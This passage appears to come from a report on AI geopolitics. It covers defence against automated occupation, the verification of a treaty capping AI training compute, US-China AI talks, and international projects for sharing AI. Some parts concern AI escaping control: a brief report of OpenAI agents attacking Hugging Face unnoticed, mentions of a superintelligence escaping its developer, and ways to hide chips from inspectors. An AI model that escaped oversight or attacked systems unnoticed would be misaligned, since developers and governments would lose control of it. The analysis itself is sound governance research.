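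Gorbachev put part of the idea into practice. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings. Western governments could see the withdrawals and knew that an invasion would need those tanks and units.

Critics objected that an army unable to attack cannot retake lost territory or rescue an ally, and that an invader who fails can retreat and try again. AI also makes it harder to tell whether a force is purely defensive. A short-range drone looks suitable for defending a border, but a truck can carry it across, and new software can change its purpose overnight. Inspectors can count bridging equipment much more easily than they can check code. Non-offensive armies also do nothing about missiles, hacking or uncontrolled AI, though they could remove one common reason for fearing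 a neighbour.

### Withholding cooperation from an occupier

Civilian-based defence does not use military weapons. The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *Civilian-Based Defense* (1990) that rulers depend on the people they rule. An occupier needs officials to keep records, engineers to run power stations and police to enforce its orders. If a government has trained its population to refuse to cooperate, an invader can seize buildings but will struggle to govern. That prospect might also deter an invasion, which makes civilian-based defence a form of deterrence by denial.

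Nonviolent resistance has a mixed record. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in March 1920, officials refused to obey them, workers went on a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 but could not find enough collaborators to form a new government. The reformist leader, Alexander Dubček, stayed in office until the following April, but Moscow eventually prevailed. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Many of these campaigns opposed domestic rulers, and hardly any had the preparation that Sharp wanted, so the figures are only indirect evidence about resisting an invader.

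AI could undermine the dependence that all of this relies on. Suppose an occupied country can produce goods worth 100 a year to the occupier, and that human police cost 30 while automated ones cost 5. The table shows the occupier's gain, assuming robots produce as much as people at no extra cost.

| | Population cooperates | Population withholds 80% of its work |
|---|---|---|
| **Human workers and human police** | 70 | −10 |
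| **Human workers and automated police** | 95 | 15 |
| **Automated workers and automated police** | 95 | 95 |

In this example, automating the police is enough to make the occupation worthwhile, and automating the workers as well makes the population's refusal irrelevant. Automated police also could not change sides. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops refused to storm the parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a similar argument about seizures of power at home, where AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has often stopped such attempts.

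The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung observed in the 1980s that noncooperation has little effect on an oppressor who does not need the people who refuse. He suggested working through intermediaries whom the oppressor does need or care about. Against an automated occupation, these might be the occupier's engineers, citizens or trading partners. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, but an occupier that controlled the training could undo this.

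An occupier would need many capable robots before it could ignore a population entirely. Until then, civilian-based defence could still make an occupation harder to sustain, particularly in countries too small to stop an invasion by force. AI surveillance that identifies strike organisers could weaken this defence much sooner than robots could, because it needs only cameras, phones and software.

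### If a lead really is decisive

All these strategies assume that a country can fall behind and still recover. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive advantage. If he is right, a country that rode out the transition would lose its independence even if it had preserved its data centres and hospitals. *Analytical Evaluation Report* considers this the central weakness of Rideout, because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself.

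Part of the reply is that a country with a lead still has to turn it into usable power, and CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* argues that this takes a workable plan. Resilience also makes a lead less likely to be decisive. If a country has well-hidden submarines, nuclear communications that do not depend on vulnerable networks, and the means to keep its population fed and supplied, its rival needs a much larger advantage to coerce it. Most countries cannot win the race anyway, so the objection does not give them a reason to race instead.

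For a country that could win, the choice between speed and resilience depends on how likely a lead is to be decisive. Suppose it would lose 100 if a rival gained a decisive lead, and extra spending on speed would raise its chance of being first by ten percentage points. If a lead is not decisive, it faces an expected loss of 30 from attacks and accidents, which the same spending on resilience would halve. Speed therefore reduces the expected loss by 10 if a lead is decisive, and resilience reduces it by 15 if it isn't. Speed is the better use of the money only if the chance that a lead is decisive is above 60%, before counting the dangers of hurrying.

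The objection remains strong if one side makes a sudden jump that its rivals do not see. Mazarr accepts that his assessment could change if crossing a single threshold left one side facing strategic defeat. Spare data centres and new submarines take years to build, so a government that waited for clear signs of such a threshold would probably be too late to become resilient.

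## Agreed limits on AI development and how they could be checked

Resilience helps a country survive whatever its rivals build. An agreement might stop them from building the most dangerous systems, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. Most of the debate about such agreements therefore concerns verification.

### Four kinds of limit

People who want to slow AI down may have different rules in mind. A pause temporarily stops work on more capable AI. A cap on training scale forbids only training runs above a certain size. Safety standards let companies build any AI that passes certain tests. A ban on superintelligence could last for decades, because it ends only when its conditions are met, such as people knowing how to control a superintelligence.

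| | What it stops | When it ends | What inspectors have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | Work on more capable AI | On a set date, or when the parties decide | Whether laboratories have stopped |
| **Cap on training scale** | Training runs above a set size | When the parties raise the cap | How many chips ran, and for how long |
| **Safety standards** | Models that fail tests | Never, though the tests change | Test results and company practices |
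| **Ban on superintelligence** | Anything that leads towards it | When the conditions are met | Chips, research and people |

Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law that relies mainly on risk assessments, outside testing and some limits on speed. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it.

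The easiest limits to check are also the crudest. Inspectors can count chips, but a cap on chips restricts models by size, whether or not they are dangerous. Safety standards address the danger directly, but someone has to judge whether a model is safe, and rival governments may not trust each other's judges.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine a ban with a cap on training. They measure the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes, and set three levels:

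- Nobody may carry out a run of more than 10²⁴ calculations.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Smaller runs are free of controls.

The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the limit would allow. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

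The treaty would require owners to keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips in a monitored facility. The limit is counted in Nvidia H100s, 16 of which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would help people evade the inspectors. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

A council of the United States and China would run the agreement at first and could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, but the two governments would also use their own intelligence agencies, because neither would rely on an international body alone.

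A suspected breach would go first to a procedure for settling disputes. If that failed, members could apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and finally act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That last step is enforcement by sabotage and carries the same dangers as MAIM, but a treaty would at least define the red line in advance. Countries outside the treaty would not have accepted that line, and Scher and colleagues propose denying them advanced chips and the machines for making them.

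Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up many benefits of AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets. They still think it is worthwhile, because even a 10% chance of human extinction far exceeds the risk governments accept from nuclear power stations, for example. Someone who expects researchers to solve the control problem within a few years might prefer a short pause. They reply that nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve, and that leaders who have prepared for a long halt can end it early.

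The draft treaty was meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research, but AI already does much of the work of building its successors. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could automate this research, controls on training would not be enough, because people could use such AI to find methods that need fewer chips. By their reasoning, a treaty signed now would also have to restrict what people do with existing models, which they expected to require more invasive inspections.

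They also thought there was no political will for a treaty, but public opinion may be less of an obstacle than they feared. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though people who want slower progress may not support foreign inspectors in American data centres.

### Counting the chips

Verification would start at the chip factories, because there are few of them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre. They would need access to Chinese factories too, since China makes its own AI chips.

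Tracking new chips misses those that companies have already sold. Suppose that the world has 5 million advanced chips and inspectors find 98% of them, which leaves 100,000 unaccounted for. If factories then produce another 15 million chips and inspectors track every one, the missing share falls from 2% to 0.5%, but the 100,000 missing chips can still train just as large a model as before. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to look for old chips as well, using sales records, compulsory reports, spies and surprise inspections. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

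### Finding the buildings

Large data centres are visible to satellites, use a lot of electricity and give off heat. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 14 megawatts including cooling, roughly as much as 10,000 American homes. A country could look for sites of this size without its rival's permission.

Energy use does not show what the computers are for, and a government could disguise it. An aluminium smelter uses hundreds of megawatts, so an extra 14 for computers would be hard to notice. A site with 100 chips uses only about as much power as a supermarket, so the government would not need to disguise it.

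The table shows what hidden sites could do if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, about half an H100's top speed in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI. The last column assumes that better methods divide the calculations needed for a given model by three each year, the historical rate Scher and colleagues use.

| Hidden chips | Power, with cooling | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time to train an equally good model three years later |
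|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | 27 days |
| **100** | 140 kilowatts | 4 months | 4 days |
| **1,000** | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | 10 hours |
| **10,000** | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | 1 hour |

The 16-chip rule works well in the first year or two. A larger hidden site would pass the limit so quickly that inspectors would have to find it before it started work. But Scher and colleagues set the limit well below the size of the largest models, so passing it would not be a disaster in itself. If a dangerous model needed a thousand times as many calculations as the limit allows, 10,000 hidden chips would take about three years to train it, which would give inspectors and spies a reasonable chance of finding them.

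### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell whether the owner is training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the monitoring and reduce the number of visits, but these devices are still at an early stage of development.

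Inspectors could also check an owner's log of everything its chips do by rerunning the calculations in a random sample of entries. If 5% of the entries are false, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are false, the chance is about 40%, so inspectors would need a larger sample. Rerunning the calculations requires the model, which is the owner's most valuable secret, so the owner might agree to this only on sealed computers that both sides trusted.

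The difference between training and running a model has also become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer trains it on the results. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which can look like serving customers. Automated research also looks like ordinary use, so monitoring would have to cover the content of the work, which is much more intrusive than measuring the amount of computing.

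### What staff could report

AI researchers might reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to research that an agreement would ban. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could protect and reward whistleblowers.

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87% chance of at least one report that year. With 20 people, the chance is only 18%. Automated research weakens verification that relies on whistleblowers, because a project that uses AI agents needs fewer people who could report it.

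Even very large projects can stay secret when a state chooses loyal staff and threatens them. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, and a treaty with inspectors might do better, but the example is a reason not to rely on staff alone to reveal violations.

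### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress is the greatest weakness of any limit based on chips. If the number of calculations needed for a given model falls by two-thirds each year, the number of chips a person may own without monitoring has to fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

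Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven by one estimate, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could make the treaty's limits useless with little warning.

This is why the draft bans research as well as large training runs. The research ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a new method may fit in a few pages of code. But inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods, so a state that made a secret discovery could not use it in any monitored data centre. To use it, the state would have to hide chips as well as researchers, which is harder than hiding only one of them.

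In early 1963, during talks on the first nuclear test ban, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed that August banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. A first agreement on AI could likewise cover only new chips and the largest data centres. However, underground testing continued for decades, and algorithmic progress could also continue under a partial agreement on AI.

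### The arms control "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, do not think that traditional arms control can work for AI. The argument has three steps:

1. Civilian and military AI often look the same, so an inspector has to look very closely to tell whether a system breaks the rules.
2. AI is built into much of the economy and the armed forces, so a close look exposes commercial and military secrets.
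3. Governments will refuse inspections that expose so much, and without inspections they cannot trust one another to keep the rules.

A technology with both features lies in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it because it is used in only a small part of the economy and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. An inspector can therefore visit an enrichment plant without learning how the country's banks, factories and air defences work.

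This is a strong argument against a treaty that tries to separate peaceful from military AI. It applies less to a cap on training scale, which holds whatever the model's purpose. Inspectors need to see much less to check whether a training run exceeds 10²⁴ calculations than to find out what the model is for. But a cap forbids good uses along with bad ones. And as methods improve, inspectors have to look at smaller sites and at the research itself, which puts the treaty back in the dead zone.

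Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise rather than limiting AI in general. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree that military systems must carry an observable mark, such as a watermark that others can verify, distinct hardware or a particular safety protocol. Similarly, the law of war already requires armies to paint hospital ships white with large red crosses, so that an enemy can spare them without searching them.

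Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for systems that met the standard, help with the cost of meeting it, and bar companies that ignored it from valuable markets. A cartel also needs far fewer members than a universal treaty, since only a few companies make the most advanced models.

The states in the cartel would have weaker reasons to cooperate. A military gains from hiding what its AI can do, and software is easier to disguise than a ship because an army can run a copy of a civilian model on unmarked computers. The Pentagon's plan to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of release also makes military and civilian AI more alike. More fundamentally, the marks would do nothing about a civilian superintelligence that escaped from its developer. The cartel would help reduce false alarms, such as mistaking a cloud computing service for a weapons project,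 but it is not a substitute for limits on superintelligence.

### A more hopeful view

Katzke and Futerman draw the opposite conclusion from the same two features. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, and that verification has worked under these conditions before. They also expect such a project to need so many chips, data centres and skilled people that only a few rich states could attempt it, so there would be few places to monitor. An agreement against superintelligence would leave countries free to compete over every other use of AI.

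The disagreement is partly about what the agreement covers. Vaynman and Volpe consider military AI in general, while Katzke and Futerman consider a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project. If a state moved its best researchers and most of its chips to a guarded site, its rivals would probably notice.

AI development has not followed the model Katzke and Futerman described in December 2024. The most advanced projects belong to companies that sell their models to millions of customers and use the same data centres for research and sales. The last step to superintelligence might be distinguishable from ordinary business, but the work leading up to it is thoroughly mixed with that business. Governments could make the two easier to separate by requiring companies to do large training runs only in registered buildings. An agreement with this requirement would itself create Katzke and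 Futerman's conditions, so those conditions are not a reason to expect the agreement to be easy.

Their point that rivals could stop a slow project before it produced any military advantage also applies to treaty enforcement. Cheating would be less attractive because the cheat would have to keep the project hidden until it was finished. As in RAND's model of a repeated race, deterrence depends on whether rivals detect the cheating before the project succeeds.

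### One company slows down

A company or country can also hold back without an agreement. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explained that the company wanted better security and alignment for its models. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A reader of the post added that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from improving its models to working on safety.

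Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its research during the delay, so it loses much less than six weeks of progress.

The group rates waiting periods more highly, during which a company is not allowed to use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei wants a law that starts with 60 to 90 days.

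| | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day waiting period** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90-day waiting period** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. They assume that the waiting period applies throughout the rapid improvement of AI. The figures for the longer waiting period also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The comparison is still informative because a waiting period slows the process by which each model speeds up the next, while a single delay to pretraining leaves most of that process running.

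A six-week delay can therefore be a real sacrifice for Anthropic while gaining the world almost no time. A whole country could gain more time by pausing, but only until others caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

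Unilateral restraint may be more valuable as an opening offer. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The test ban treaty followed within two months. An earlier informal halt had collapsed after almost three years, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The 1963 offer had two advantages: anyone could check it, and negotiators were already close to a deal. A rival government cannot easily check whether Anthropic is training a model. The outside evaluators who now work inside the company could confirm whether it is, but Chinese officials would have to believe them.

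Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping controls on chip exports, but his plan does not depend on a treaty. Lifland disagrees, because he thinks the American lead is probably too short to do without one. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to go as slowly as it could without losing.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments now discuss AI regularly but have not agreed to limit it. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their officials held talks on AI, including a round shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. During the visit, the leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting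 AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes it sound more ambitious than it is. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". The Chinese version of the announcement calls it an AI dialogue.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out the plans on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He also expected them to warn each other directly of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that none of this commits either country to slow down.

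An incident channel could still be valuable. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital network, a quick message might persuade Chinese leaders that the intrusion was an accident and help them stop it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A developer also has to notice an incident before its government can report it, and OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

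Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a statement of November 2024, in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be very difficult to verify, because an officer who approves every target the software suggests would also count as "involved". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on minimum safety rules, but gives no details of what they would require.

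At the same summit, Trump publicly opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on its dangers, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect this to strain relations. The restrictions slow Chinese AI but give China a reason to build its own supply of chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

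## Sharing the technology, and the choices of smaller states

Sharing the technology would weaken the motive for building the most dangerous systems first, whereas agreed limits would stop countries from building them. Countries race hardest when they expect the loser to get very little, so a guarantee that the loser will also do well should make the race less intense. Sharing matters even more to the many countries that have no chance of winning.

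### What a guaranteed share changes

In the race model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that races against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, *x* is a cautious country's chance of beating a racing one, and *c* is the shared harm from racing. The table shows how the result changes as *B* rises, if *A* is 100, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10.

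| Value of coming second (*B*) | Gain from racing | How sure a country must be of its rival's caution before it is cautious too |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | 16 | It races however sure it is |
| **70** | 6 | 60% |
| **90** | 2 | 20% |

Raising *B* from 20 to 70 cuts the gain from racing from 16 to 6. That is below the cost of 10, so joint caution becomes stable. Joint racing remains stable too, so the countries still need some trust in each other, but less as the share grows.

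The turning point is a *B* of 50 if sharing doesn't reduce the winner's benefits, as might be the case with a vaccine design that both countries can use. If the share comes out of the winner's benefits, *A* falls as *B* rises and the gap closes twice as fast. A transfer of just over 15 would then be enough, leaving the winner with almost 85 and the loser with a little more than 35.

Money is less likely to dissuade a country from racing if the country fears being dominated. If it values coming second at −100, a share worth 50 raises that value only to −50, and racing is still worth 30. A guarantee would have to cover the country's security as well as its income.

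Some kinds of sharing could make a race worse. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that giving a lagging state the technology itself might tempt it into a race it would otherwise avoid. Suppose racing would raise a distant follower's chance of winning only from 1% to 5%. With a prize gap of 80, the gain from racing is 3.2, so the follower stays out. If shared technology means that racing would raise its chance from 20% to 40%, the gain is 16. Sharing profits or the use of finished systems avoids this problem better than sharing the methods for building them.

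### Three ways to share

Governments could promise one another access to the benefits of AI, set up a joint research body, or give a single international project the exclusive right to build the most advanced systems.

| | Who controls it | What stops a member from leaving with the knowledge | Where power concentrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guaranteed access** | The leading state and its companies | Members get results, not methods | In the leading state, which can cut others off |
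| **Joint research body** | A board of member governments | Security rules and the threat of expulsion | Nowhere new, since others can still build their own AI |
| **Exclusive project** | Member governments, usually voting by investment | A ban on outside projects, and models that no member can unlock alone | In the project, and in anyone who seizes it |

### Guaranteed access

Sharing can also benefit the giver. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. The same reasoning could justify sharing AI that detects new diseases or repairs software.

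A country that leaves a sharing agreement can take computing power and technical training with it, whereas money or answers from a model running abroad give it no secret methods to take. Dennis and colleagues mention Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology, as a model for giving AI to countries that accept safety rules. The precedent is also a warning, because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

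The leading state might also stop sharing its model. A country that had rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign model could be worse off after losing it than if it had never adopted it. The leading state might be able to extract concessions just by threatening to withdraw the model.

Foreigners could instead own shares in the companies that develop AGI, with some protection against expropriation, as *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes. This could begin quickly, because the companies and the stock markets already exist. But a Kenyan shareholder in an American company would own a claim on future dividends rather than a data centre, and the American government could still nationalise the company or tax away its profits.

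### A CERN for AI

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member countries share machines that few of them could afford alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a similar body for trustworthy AI, run mainly by European countries, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders. A board of political representatives would decide strategy, with votes partly weighted by investment, and an executive director would run the laboratory.

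CERN publishes its physics, and its discovery of the Higgs boson can't be used to build weapons. An AI laboratory would have secrets to protect, so the plan divides its work into two security tiers. Full members could use the more sensitive tier, while partial members could use only the less sensitive one. The board could suspend or expel a country that passed on technology without permission.

An expelled country would lose access to the laboratory's future models and shared computers, though its scientists would keep what they had learned. This loss would be serious only while the laboratory was ahead of what the country could do alone or buy elsewhere. Such a lead may be difficult to achieve on the proposed budget of €30–35 billion over three years, about a twentieth of what four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026 alone.

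A joint laboratory of this kind concentrates little power because it doesn't stop anyone else from developing AI. For the same reason, it doesn't end the race, and it would become another competitor if it tried to build the most advanced models. It would be more useful for safety research and for training officials to evaluate AI built by others.

### One exclusive project

The strictest version of an international project would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a less strict version in detail. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and later superintelligence. Members would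 need the project's approval and supervision to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ calculations.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these decisions, but it would need the support of at least five of the eight other founders to pass one.

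The main danger is that the United States would take over the project once it had produced AGI. To guard against this, Forethought proposes putting half of the computing outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. It also proposes encrypting the project's models and dividing the pieces among the founders, so that nobody could unlock a model unless two-thirds of them agreed.

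These measures would make a takeover harder, but a model has to be unlocked while it is running, so whoever controls the building may find a way to copy it. The switches would also work only on the project's chips, so a country that had used AGI to design and build its own chips could ignore the switches.

A monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken, but it would also put the world's most powerful technology in one institution with an American majority. Forethought accepts this because it thinks the United States or its companies would otherwise probably build AGI with no foreign oversight. This argument is reasonable for Britain or Japan but weak for China, which could join only as an ordinary member.

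The plan reserves 10% of the project's equity for all countries that keep its rules, half of it divided equally and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get about 0.9% of the total equity. It could buy more from the 23% on sale to later members. It would also get access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. This is still far less than the generous second prize that makes caution stable in the race model. Chinese leaders might see the project as a bid for dominance by nine countries instead of one.

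### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed an exclusive international project for nuclear weapons. Under the plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

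Five days later the Soviet Union proposed instead that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and work out controls afterwards. As *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts, the haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments set up in 1957, was much weaker.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the period from 1944 to 1951 in GovAI's *International Control of Powerful Technology*. According to the summary quoted in *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they found that radical plans for control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also thought secrecy would probably play an important and perhaps harmful role.

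The comparison with AI is strongest in the order of concessions. Baruch asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research in return for an American promise to disarm later. If the United States had not kept its promise, it would still have had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would have been years further from getting one. An AI project that asked China to stop training models now, in return for a share of superintelligence later, would have the same flaw. The Soviet Union also expected to catch up, and China may expect the same.

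In other ways AI is an easier case. The United States already had the bomb in 1946, but nobody has superintelligence, so no country would have to give it up. Each side can still fear losing, so a guaranteed share is valuable to both. An American AI system that escaped could also harm China directly, whereas Soviet leaders had no reason to think an American bomb would act on its own.

International control is harder for AI than it was for atomic energy in two respects. People can copy a model in minutes, whereas uranium has to be mined. Atomic energy also had hardly any civilian use in 1946, so placing it under an international authority would not have put a large part of any country's economy under foreign control.

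ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* points out that, although the Baruch Plan failed, later talks on limiting strategic arms had more modest aims and still helped to slow the arms race. But the first agreement from those talks came in 1972, 26 years after the plan was proposed, and by then both sides had built thousands of weapons. If a lead in superintelligence is decisive, there may be no time for a second attempt at an agreement.

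### What countries that cannot win can do

The United States and China together had about 90% of the world's large-scale AI computing power in May 2025, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Other countries hope to become strong in one part of the industry, but Segal warns that they will never catch up if AI learns to improve itself rapidly. Adrien Abecassis, Jonathan Barry and colleagues call the more advanced of these countries "AI bridge powers" in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

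*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) concludes that Europe is not prepared for AGI. The EU hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and its best models are 6 to 12 months behind the most advanced. Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order a report on what to do, ideally within six months.

The easiest option for a smaller state is an alliance with a leader in AI. Britain has agreed a £31 billion investment partnership with American technology companies, and a fund backed by the United Arab Emirates is helping to pay for American data centres. An ally gets good AI quickly and cheaply, but the leader can change its policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on the advanced chips that 18 EU countries, most of them NATO members, could buy. Europeans had no control over that decision or the Trump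 administration's decision to cancel the rules a few months later.

**Control over part of the supply chain** gives a country something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, whose most advanced chip-printing machines have no rival. Their laser system alone has 457,329 parts, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon spent billions of dollars trying to develop such machines before giving up. But Negele and colleagues think this gives Europe only limited influence, because ASML relies on American technology, Europe relies on American troops, and China could retaliate against European trade.

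Another weakness is that an embargo on new machines would work slowly. It would not affect the chips that American companies already own, and factories could keep using their existing machines for a while. Refusing to maintain those machines would work faster, but would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. ASML is therefore good leverage in a negotiation that lasts years, but would be of little use in the last months before superintelligence.

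Europe can also bargain over access to its market of 440 million people, since AI companies need customers to pay for ever larger training runs. Access to that market would matter less to a country that could use AI to produce most of what it wanted at home.

Smaller countries could build their own AI together. The EU plans up to five very large computing centres with about 500,000 advanced chips between them by 2027 or 2028, but OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. Tax and budget measures in the EU also need unanimous consent, so one government can delay the funding. A coalition might do better by negotiating as a bloc than by competing. Forethought suggests that democracies other than the United States should agree on terms among themselves before approaching it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany each supply something that advanced chipmaking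 needs, and together they would be difficult to replace.

A nuclear deterrent protects a country's survival without any AI, as long as it works. France and Britain already have deterrents and could make them harder to defeat, for example by putting some French missiles on trucks. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and if several of them, fearing AI, tried to acquire some, they might provoke the attacks they wanted to deter. Nuclear weapons also wouldn't get any country a share of AI's benefits.

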